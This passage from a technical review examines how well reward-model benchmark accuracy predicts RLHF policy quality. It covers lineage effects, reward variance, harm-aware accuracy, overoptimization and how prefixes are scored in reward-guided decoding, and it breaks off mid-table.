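| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models in the first two rows differ only in their starting model. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the benchmark score by 4 to 5 points and improved best-of-16, but made the policy after PPO 5 to 6 points worse. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have improved the policy by 0.4 points, while another reward model would have improved it by 6.6. The selection regret, which is the performance lost by trusting the benchmark, would have been 94% of the possible gain.

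Malik and colleagues call this an effect of lineage, the chain of training stages a model has been through. Both starting models descend from the same pretrained network, Llama 3.1 8B Base, and differ only in their later training. A reward model from the same family as the policy may therefore still differ too much in lineage. Training data had a smaller effect. PPO produced lower scores with reward models trained only on Skywork data than with those also trained on the Tulu data, whose prompts the team used for PPO.

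The choice of reward models determines the correlation, which the published scores allow a reader to calculate:

| Reward models included | Number | Pearson correlation, RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.21 |
| All except the three deliberately weak ones | 14 | −0.72 |
| Same lineage and data source as the policy, including the weak ones | 12 | 0.88 |
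| Same lineage and data source, without the weak ones | 9 | −0.26 |

A paper could honestly report any of these correlations. The 0.88 reflects how well the benchmark identifies broken reward models. The −0.72 comes mostly from the three reward models built on Llama Instruct, which have the highest benchmark scores and some of the weakest policies. The −0.26 comes from policies that score within 1.2 points of each other and is probably noise. The Spearman correlation for all 17 is −0.04. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, so better test items would probably not have solved the problem.

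The evidence on lineage so far comes from only one policy and one alternative starting model. The gap persisted when the team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, but they did not identify its cause. They also tried several settings and reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which could hide overoptimization because a policy that peaked and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

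### Newer results for and against accuracy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, varied the policy as well. They chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with RLOO, repeating each combination three times. They used ArmoRM, which wasn't among the 13, as the gold reward both to test the reward models' accuracy and to score the final policies. The test prompts came from the training set.

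Although these conditions should have favored accuracy, its Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The team found similar patterns when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, changed the prompts or the gold model, or had a GPT model judge the policies. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to harm training. It usually predicted results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and RLHF results.

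Other studies reach more favourable conclusions. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts downstream performance. It contains 2,830 response pairs in which both responses are good but only one suits the particular user. They used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO, and a larger language model checked the resulting answers against each user's requirements. Accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-16, while two older personalized test sets reached no more than 0.14.

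That conclusion is too strong for a sample of six reward models. If accuracy were unrelated to the results, a correlation of at least 0.37 would still occur about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals, but these are for each reward model's benchmark accuracy, not for the correlation across reward models.

The correlation is low because of one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was by far the least accurate but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and PPO results would be 0.90. The most accurate reward model, InternLM2-7B, produced the best policy, so a team that followed the benchmark would have picked the right model. The PPO runs also look unstable. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the policy's score more than doubled on lifestyle questions but fell by more than half on the other two subjects.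 Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may have contributed.

The clearest recent support for accuracy comes from research on search agents, language models that look up information before answering. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes training an agent based on Qwen3-8B with two reward models. An independent judge rated the agent's work on 512 questions from 1 to 7. The share of ratings of 5 or higher rose from 19% to 40% with the more accurate reward model, and to about 10 points less than that with the other. The difference is substantial for someone choosing between the two, but it is only one comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the better reward model.

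An earlier result suggested that high accuracy could even be harmful. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models with PPO, using versions of a reward model saved at different points in its own training. The best policies came from moderately accurate versions. But the judges of relevance, factuality and completeness were also reward models, with accuracies of only 70 to 78%. That is about the same as the most accurate versions tested, so the judges' scores are weak evidence that those versions were too accurate. The more accurate versions had also been trained for longer, so the study can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of overfitting.

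### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Algorithm | Criterion | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with varied label noise | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | Simulated gold reward | Spearman 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, all strong on RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Human votes | Pearson 0.77; negative for RewardBench |
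| Malik and colleagues | 17, including 3 weak ones | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine tasks | Pearson 0.72, or −0.72 without the weak ones |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with a wide range of scores | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | Simulated gold reward | Spearman below 0.4, some negative |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | Language-model judge | Spearman 0.37 |
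| *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* | 2 | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | Language-model judge | More accurate one trained the better policy |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Several, 7 to 72 billion parameters | AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B | RLHF | ArenaHard, a chat test | Related overall, unreliable above 90 |
| Chen and colleagues | Versions of Longformer | Three T5 models | PPO | Learned judges | Best policies at moderate accuracy |

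The range of reward models accounts for part of the variation. Psychometricians have a formula for what happens to a correlation r when the spread of test scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original size:

new correlation = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the candidates in the study by Wen and colleagues had varied half as much in accuracy, their Pearson correlation of 0.64 would fall to 0.38 under the standard formula for range restriction, which assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. A team choosing among the top five reward models on a leaderboard faces an even narrower range of accuracy. But a narrow range can't explain every weak correlation, because Shang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models of widely varying quality and still found weak correlations.

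The training algorithm probably matters too. In the DPO experiment, each reward model was used once, to rank a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, so only the order of its scores affected the training data. This is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring responses from a changing policy.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a direct comparison of best-of-N and PPO, using several versions of a reward model on the same prompts. Three of the versions performed about equally well in best-of-N. During PPO, gold reward quickly fell for two of the three as the policy learned to exploit them. A team that relied on best-of-N results instead of running PPO would have had no reason to avoid those two. No study in the table trained the same policy with the same reward models under both DPO and PPO, so it is unknown how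 much of the 0.77 is due to DPO.

Differences in the criterion are harder to assess. Using a simulated gold reward model both to label the test pairs and to judge the policies should strengthen the correlation, because it removes any disagreement between annotators and users. Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both did this, but they found weaker correlations than Frick and colleagues did with human votes. The mismatch between a benchmark's labels and real users' preferences is therefore not the main reason that accuracy predicts PPO and RLOO results poorly. Razin and colleagues point to another possible reason, which is that accuracy doesn't measure the spread of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses.

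### Does it help to test on the policy's own responses?

Wen and colleagues conclude that a good test of a reward model does not require responses from the policy it will train, although the lineage effect suggests testing the two together. They replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy in their PPO runs. The Spearman correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original responses and between 0.53 and 0.60 for responses from three other models. The advantage over the original responses is only about 0.04, so it is uncertain. For best-of-N, the policy's own responses gave a correlation of 0.64, lower than any of the alternatives.

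This is compatible with the lineage effect. Wen and colleagues changed which model wrote the test responses, while Malik and colleagues changed which model the reward model was built from. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models all shared the policy's lineage, so there was no lineage mismatch for a test on the policy's own responses to detect.

Such a test might have missed the problem anyway. In the best-of-16 test, Malik and colleagues used responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy that they trained with PPO. The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among those responses, yet PPO with them produced some of the worst policies. Since these models could judge the policy's answers before PPO, the problem either arose once PPO began to change the policy or came from a property of the scores that best-of-16 doesn't use.

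A reward model can also work well when its lineage differs from the policy's. In the DPO experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward came third although it has no connection to the Llama policy, while a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 produced no improvement. InternLM2-7B also produced the best policy in the PPO experiment by Ma and colleagues, where the policy came from the Qwen family. Shang and colleagues used the same 13 reward models for policies from three families, so most of their combinations must have been mismatched. This may have lowered their correlations, but they did not test whether it did.

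Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the leading reward model's recipe instead of downloading the model. A team would turn its own starting policy into a reward model and train it on the leader's preference data, plus data covering the prompts it plans to use for PPO. In their project, one pass of training for an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours, about a twelfth of the compute for a PPO run. The result may score lower on the benchmark than the original. But in their experiments, a reward model that scored 68 and shared the policy's lineage led to a much better policy than one that scored 73 and didn't.

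## Why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly

RLHF algorithms use the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores. Accuracy also counts every misordered pair equally, although some errors ruin training, some make no difference and a few speed it up.

### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores lie for the responses that a policy is likely to give to one prompt. Razin and colleagues define it as:

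reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

The average is over responses y that the policy generates for prompt x, and r̄(x) is their mean score. The result depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because more likely responses get more weight.

Suppose a policy writes responses A, B, C and D with equal probability, and their gold rewards are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy stores one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If π(y) is the probability of response y, training changes its logit at this rate:

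π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

Three sets of scores lead to very different training:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance | Change in A's logit | Initial rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (gold) | 100% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0125 |
| 0.43, 0.41, 0.39, 0.37 | 100% | 0.0005 | 0.0075 | 0.00125 |
| 1.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 50% | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.0144 |

The second reward model ranks the responses perfectly, but the gaps between its scores are a tenth of the size, so the policy improves ten times more slowly. The third puts B, C and D in the wrong order, but it raises the gold reward more than eleven times as fast as the second because it gives A a large lead. At first it raises the gold reward slightly faster than the gold scores do.

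Multiplying all the scores by ten would undo a uniform tenfold compression, but it would also amplify sampling noise, because in practice algorithms estimate each update from a few sampled responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the trends they observed.

For language models, they prove a lower limit on the time t that training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

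t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's own score. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps. Because the proof gives only a minimum time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

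Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that is almost always wrong. Their accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Their inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and gives the rest low scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, yet the policy would soon learn the good response. The same proof works for almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't show that accurate reward models tend to train policies slowly. For best-of-N, by contrast, they show that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one.

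### How well variance predicts training results

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM's scores served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but nearly removed the gaps between scores on those prompts.

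The main experiment and four reruns with a smaller policy gave these Pearson correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, which in this setup covered half of the training prompts:

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
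| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different score normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The 0.83 is the most favourable result for variance alone. With six reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.98, and the four reruns gave only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy was a more reliable predictor, with results above 0.7 in all but one experiment. In that experiment, the five ordinary reward models had similar variances, so variance could do little to distinguish them.

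The contrast between variance and accuracy in the main experiment also depends on the sixth reward model, which the team built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy correlate at 0.999, so either would have predicted the results about equally well. Someone choosing among ordinary reward models may find that the two measures often agree.

What counts as "low variance" depends on how the team normalized the scores. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all responses to 500 prompts, which makes the total variance 1. Pythia-2.8B's highest reward variance, 0.63, therefore means that 63% of the variance was between responses to the same prompt and 37% between prompts. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how a reward model's average score differs between prompts, so a reward model could get a low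 figure just because that average varies a lot. In the last rerun, the team instead gave all the reward models the same average spread within prompts during training. The original variance figures then had a correlation of only 0.28 with the gold gain.

GRPO also evens out differences in the spread of rewards, since it divides by their standard deviation for each prompt. The team used GRPO only with four public reward models, so it is unclear whether training would still have been slow with the model whose reward spread they had narrowed.

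Accuracy became more useful as training went on. ArmoRM's scores had a variance of 0.26, lower than the variance for any of the five trained models, and at least one of those five improved the policy faster than ArmoRM in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models, and reward hacking could make it fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

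*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to DPO and says Razin and colleagues established that variance matters more than accuracy. The reruns don't support such a general claim. *ReDit* (2025) builds on the same theory by adding random noise to discrete rewards, and reports faster training and better results. But noise that averages to zero carries no information about which response is better, and in a basic policy-gradient method it leaves the average update unchanged. The variance theorem therefore doesn't explain the reported gains.

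An older result only partly fits the variance explanation. In the T5 experiments by Chen and colleagues, moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. Their rewards varied more than those of the most accurate models on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality. This comparison measured variation over the course of training rather than the spread within one prompt.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

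Shang and four colleagues examined which responses gain probability during training. Four of the five researchers also worked on the variance study. One of their examples has five possible responses. The best has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The starting policy produces the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45% in total, so the average gold reward is 0.

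If the team trains on the gold rewards, the best response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best response becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward. If the policy comes to write the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the best response's logit rises at only about 0.002, so the policy takes a long time to move away from the mediocre response.

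If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average score falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre response's logit falls. The policy moves straight towards the best response, although the reward model orders only four of the seven unequal pairs correctly.

The same example shows a limit of using reward variance to predict training speed. Under the starting policy, the variance is 0.82 with the gold rewards and 0.19 with the faulty ones, but training with the gold rewards is slower. Their variance collapses later in training, when almost all responses are the mediocre one.

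Other errors in the same example would have different effects:

| Error | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores 1.2 | Harmful | Training favours it over the best response |
| A fairly common bad response scores 0.8 | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| A bad response scores −0.3 instead of −1 | Benign | Its score is still below average, so it generally loses probability |
| An extremely rare response gets the wrong score | Benign in a short run | The policy hardly ever writes it |
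| The common mediocre response scores −1 | Beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough. The guaranteed difference grows slowly, though. Making the best response 1,000 times rarer widens the ratio between their bounds on training time by only about 70%, although the actual ratio could grow faster. The analysis covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy. But if the policy's internal representations of the two responses are similar, learning the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one, and a low score for the mediocre response may then do harm.

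They found a similar trap when training a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. Each prompt set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the reward gave partial credit, half a point for each constraint met, the policy could learn the easier constraint and never learn the harder one. In the setting where partial credit failed, rewarding only responses that met both constraints taught the policy both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit worked well when the two constraints were about equally difficult.

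### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to create harm-aware accuracy, which forgives some of the errors that ordinary accuracy counts. It marks a pair as correct when:

r(rejected response) < the larger of r(preferred response) and r̄

Here r̄ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the average is 2.0, the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1.2. The order is wrong, but training should still make the rejected response less likely because its score is below average. Harm-aware accuracy therefore doesn't count this error, but it would if the rejected response scored above the average, at 2.6 for example.

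Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the preferred response is the best one available and the reward model scores it low, the policy may not learn it, but the reward model still gets full credit. The measure identifies errors that are probably harmless, but it doesn't establish that a reward model will teach the policy anything useful.

In the test with 13 reward models and four policies, harm-aware accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward better for some policies than for others. Switching from ordinary to harm-aware accuracy raised the Spearman correlation with that gain from 0.14 to 0.29 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from −0.11 to about 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The correlation hardly changed for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, from −0.21 to −0.18, and was 0.34 with both measures for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

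Selection regret shows what these differences would mean for a team that trains with one reward model. The following figures give the percentage of the best available gain in gold reward that the team would lose under each selection rule:

| Policy | RewardBench 2 leader | Highest accuracy on training prompts | Highest harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Random choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
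| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36% | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21% | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 24% | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% | 3% | 14% |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy yields the best reward model for both Llama policies. For OLMo, all three selection rules do worse than random choice. Random choice has high average regret for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct because one reward model ruined the policy, so most of the rules' apparent benefit in that row comes from avoiding that model.

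Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on RewardBench 2 among the 13 reward models, but the policy trained with it was one of the four worst in every row. Disagreement between Skywork and ArmoRM, which supplied the gold reward, could explain some of this. But a GPT judge also ranked the Skywork-trained policy second from last for both Llama models.

Harm-aware accuracy doesn't fix the problem of unsuitable test prompts. When Shang and colleagues measured it on RewardBench 2, using ArmoRM to relabel the pairs, the same reward model had the highest harm-aware accuracy for all four policies, but it also produced one of the four smallest gains every time. They conclude that teams should test reward models on prompts similar to those they will use in training.

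### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to answers with a worked example and 0 to all others. For a policy that includes an example in 30% of its answers, the reward variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For a policy that includes one in 0.1% of its answers, the variance is about 0.001. The second policy almost never writes an answer that the reward model would reinforce, so it has little to learn from. A reward model that favours something the second policy already does occasionally could train it faster. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains faster can depend on the policy, even when the policies start with the same average gold reward.

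They also trained six policies with four public reward models. Each cell gives the gain in gold reward with RLOO. From left to right, the reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench:

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
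| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The RewardBench leader had the largest gain for four of the six policies, although its lead in the last row is too small to mean much. Its gain was 16% below the best for Pythia-1B and 13% below the best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. These results support the view that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they also show that a benchmark can be a reasonable guide when the candidates differ widely in quality.

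The ranking of the reward models also depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, the RewardBench leader trained the worst Pythia-1B policy, with a gain of 0.067 compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage, and all four reward models gave similar results.

Choosing a reward model by variance alone would have meant picking RM-Gemma-2B every time, because it had the highest reward variance for all six policies. It also raised its own score the most, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and had the lowest gold gain in four of the six rows.

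The results from Shang and colleagues include a more extreme case. InternLM2-1.8B was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training against it lowered the gold reward so far that the trained policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its own starting version. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, the sixth highest. Its RewardBench 2 score of 39.0 wouldn't have been a reliable warning, since RM-Gemma-2B scored only 30.6 and trained the second-best policy for both OLMo and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The lineage effect on RewardBench 2 can't explain why InternLM2 did so much better with OLMo than with Llama, since it is unrelated to both.

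### Low test error and high regret

A reward model can also be almost perfect on the starting policy's responses and still lead to a very bad policy after enough training. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to:

π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses has a gold reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 2. All other responses have a gold reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Its average error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.0003. The optimal policy produces the overrated responses 0.5% of the time with λ = 0.5, 69% with λ = 0.2, and more than 99.9% with λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the average gold reward is almost −1, although a policy that avoided these responses would have scored 0. The gap in average gold reward between a policy and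 the best possible policy is called regret.

This is consistent with the finding that errors on very rare responses are benign, because that finding applies to training runs of limited length. In the simple logit model without a KL penalty, a rare response's probability rises sharply after a time of roughly 1 / (initial probability × score advantage). Here that is 5,000 units of time, compared with 50 if the bad kind had started at 1%. A short run could end before the error matters, while a longer one would move towards the bad optimum. Real policies can get there sooner, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

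Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, make the general point that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with high regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model and argues that a reward model must stay reliable in the regions that optimization leads to, which held-out pairs may not cover.

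### What to measure before training

A team can estimate reward variance without any human labels. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses from the starting policy for each of 500 prompts, so each reward model had to score 5,000 responses. The team should check the variance on individual prompts as well as the average, because a reward model may separate responses well on half of the prompts and barely at all on the rest. Very low variance is a reason to inspect or reject a reward model. Above that level, the evidence doesn't justify preferring the reward model with the highest variance.

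With gold labels for some of those responses, the team can also measure on-policy accuracy. They can average the sampled scores to compute harm-aware accuracy on labelled pairs from the training prompts. High variance is particularly bad when on-policy accuracy is low, because the policy will learn quickly from misleading scores. Careful labelling matters most for responses with above-average scores, since training will make them more common.

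Accuracy matters more when the candidate reward models have similar variance, when training is long or when the KL penalty is weak. For a long run, the team should also sample new responses from intermediate versions of the policy and check whether the highest-scoring ones are still good, because accuracy on the starting policy's responses is not enough.

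## Scoring unfinished text: why accuracy on whole answers says little about prefixes

Guided decoding applies a reward model to prefixes, whereas best-of-N and RLHF apply it to finished responses, the kind of text it was trained on.

### How guided decoding uses the scores

For each likely next token, guided decoding combines the token's probability with the score of the prefix that the token would create. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give the usual rule:

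combined score of token v = log π₀(v | x, z) + β · r(x, z + v)

Here x is the prompt, z is the text so far, z + v is that text with the new token, π₀ is the unmodified policy, and β sets how much the reward model counts. The system can take the token with the highest combined score. It can also sample, in which case it multiplies each token's probability by exp(β · r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 and invented scores, the prefix "The capital of Australia is" might continue like this:

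| Next token | Policy's probability | Score of the new prefix | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 2 | 0.68 |
| a | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |

"Canberra" should clearly score above "Sydney". The right score for "a" is less obvious, because the sentence could continue with "a planned city called Canberra" or "a large port called Sydney".

### What training leaves undefined

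Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses can assign any real number to any unfinished response. The loss contains only the scores of finished responses, which end with an end-of-text token. A prefix lacks that token, so its score doesn't affect the loss.

Their proof treats a response's score as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Suppose training gives a three-token response a score of 3. The contributions could be 1, 1 and 1; 0, 0 and 3; or 5, −4 and 2. The loss is the same in each case, but the score after two tokens is 2, 0 or 1, respectively. Training provides too few equations to determine the contributions.

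In an extreme case, a reward model could score every prefix 0 and distinguish good responses from bad ones only at the last token. Its benchmark accuracy could still be perfect, because the benchmark compares only finished responses, but the policy would get no guidance on any earlier token.

The theorem describes what training permits, which may differ from what it produces. A real network scores prefixes and finished text with the same parameters, so its prefix scores can't vary freely and may be informative by accident. Only measurements can show how informative they are.

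### Expected value and best reachable value

Even with the gold reward of every finished response, we would still have to decide what a prefix's score should measure. Suppose the policy finishes prefix A with a reward of 4 or 1, equally often, and always finishes prefix B with a reward of 3. B ranks higher if the score is the expected reward (3 versus 2.5), but A ranks higher if the score is the best reachable reward (4 versus 3).

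The better choice depends on what the search does next. If the policy simply finishes the response once, B is better. If the system samples k completions of the chosen prefix and keeps the best, A yields this on average:

4 − 3 · (1/2)^k

The expected score of the best completion of A is 2.5 with one completion, 3.25 with two and 3.81 with four, so A is better as soon as the system samples twice. A would be better even with a single completion if more than two thirds of the policy's completions of it were good. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that, in general, expected value is the right score when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it.

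Guided decoding often aims for the optimal policy under RLHF's KL penalty, which weights each finished response by π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)), with β = 1/λ. Adding up these weights over all responses that begin with z gives the prefix score that would achieve this exactly:

score(z) = (1/β) · log(average of exp(β · r(y)))

The average is over the unmodified policy's completions of z. When β is small, the score is close to the expected value, and when β is large, it approaches the best reachable value. Prefix A scores 2.77 with β = 0.25 and 3.36 with β = 1, while B scores 3 with both, so B is the better choice at the first decoding setting and A at the second. Rashid and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is intractable because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length.

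A benchmark of paired finished responses would test only whether the reward model ranks the responses worth 4, 3 and 1 in that order. The model could rank every pair correctly and still score either prefix higher.

### What the scores mean in each method

The ARGS method uses a full-answer reward model directly on prefixes, so the theorem applies to it as stated. Other methods train a model to score prefixes, but they differ in what the scores estimate.

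*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) trains a small reward model to predict a finished text's label from every prefix. The training loss is squared error, so the ideal prediction for a prefix is the average label of the training texts that begin with it. In PARGS, Rashid and colleagues instead cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and label the preferred response's prefix as preferred. With unlimited data, PARGS scores give the probability that a training response with one prefix beats a training response with the other. If the better response always wins, responses that begin with A beat those that begin with B half of the time, so PARGS rates the two prefixes equally.

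Controlled Decoding trains a value function on rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the policy. An ordinary reward model scores the finished rollouts, and the value function learns to predict their average score. Changing the policy requires new rollouts.

In a follow-up, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, show that both PARGS and Controlled Decoding can underrate the beginning of the best response. In their example for Controlled Decoding, the policy finishes one prefix with a reward of 6 or −6, equally often, and another always with 4. Controlled Decoding scores them 0 and 4. Their own method, FaRMA, trains each prefix's score to match the highest score among its one-token extensions:

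V(z) = maximum over v of V(z + v)

Applying this rule at every step to the end of the response makes V(z) the best reachable reward. The researchers argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the policy the method is meant to improve. That is reasonable only if the rest of the search can find the ending worth 6. If the policy finishes the response unaided, the prefix worth 4 is the better choice. Using the best reachable reward may also be more vulnerable to reward model errors, because one overrated ending raises the score of every prefix that leads to it.

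In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) express a response's reward as a sum of log-probabilities, one per token, from a second language model. They train this model on pairs of finished responses, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so reward can't shift between tokens as freely as in the theorem. They prove that this form can represent any reward function, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt.

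But the proof is about whole responses, and GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token. Suppose the policy begins with A or B equally often, the three endings are the only ones possible, and β = 1. The RLHF target would begin with A 59% of the time, but GenARM with perfect rewards would do so 74% of the time.

A system can also finish each candidate before scoring it. The reward model then scores only complete text, so its accuracy on whole answers becomes relevant again. Averaging the scores of several completions estimates the expected value, and taking the highest score estimates the best reachable value. But with ten candidates per token, a 200-token response would require about 200,000 tokens of completions. Choosing among ten candidates every 50 tokens would reduce this to about 5,000 tokens, the length of 25 ordinary responses.

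| Method | Meaning of a prefix's score | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | None that training guarantees | Either |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | Average label of training texts that begin this way | B |
| PARGS | How often training responses that begin this way win | Tie |
| Controlled Decoding | Average reward of the policy's continuations | B |
| FaRMA | Reward of the best continuation | A |
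| GenARM | Total weight of all continuations, with better ones counting for more | A |
| Finishing each candidate | Average or best of the sampled completions | B or A |

The table assumes that the training texts finish A well and badly equally often.

### Measured quality and cost

In their 2025 comparison, Rashid and colleagues guided Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it summarized 100 Reddit posts. A separate full-answer reward model graded the summaries, with standard errors between 0.14 and 0.19. "Model calls" counts calls to the policy and the reward model for one summary:

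| Method | Average reward | Minutes for the whole task | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
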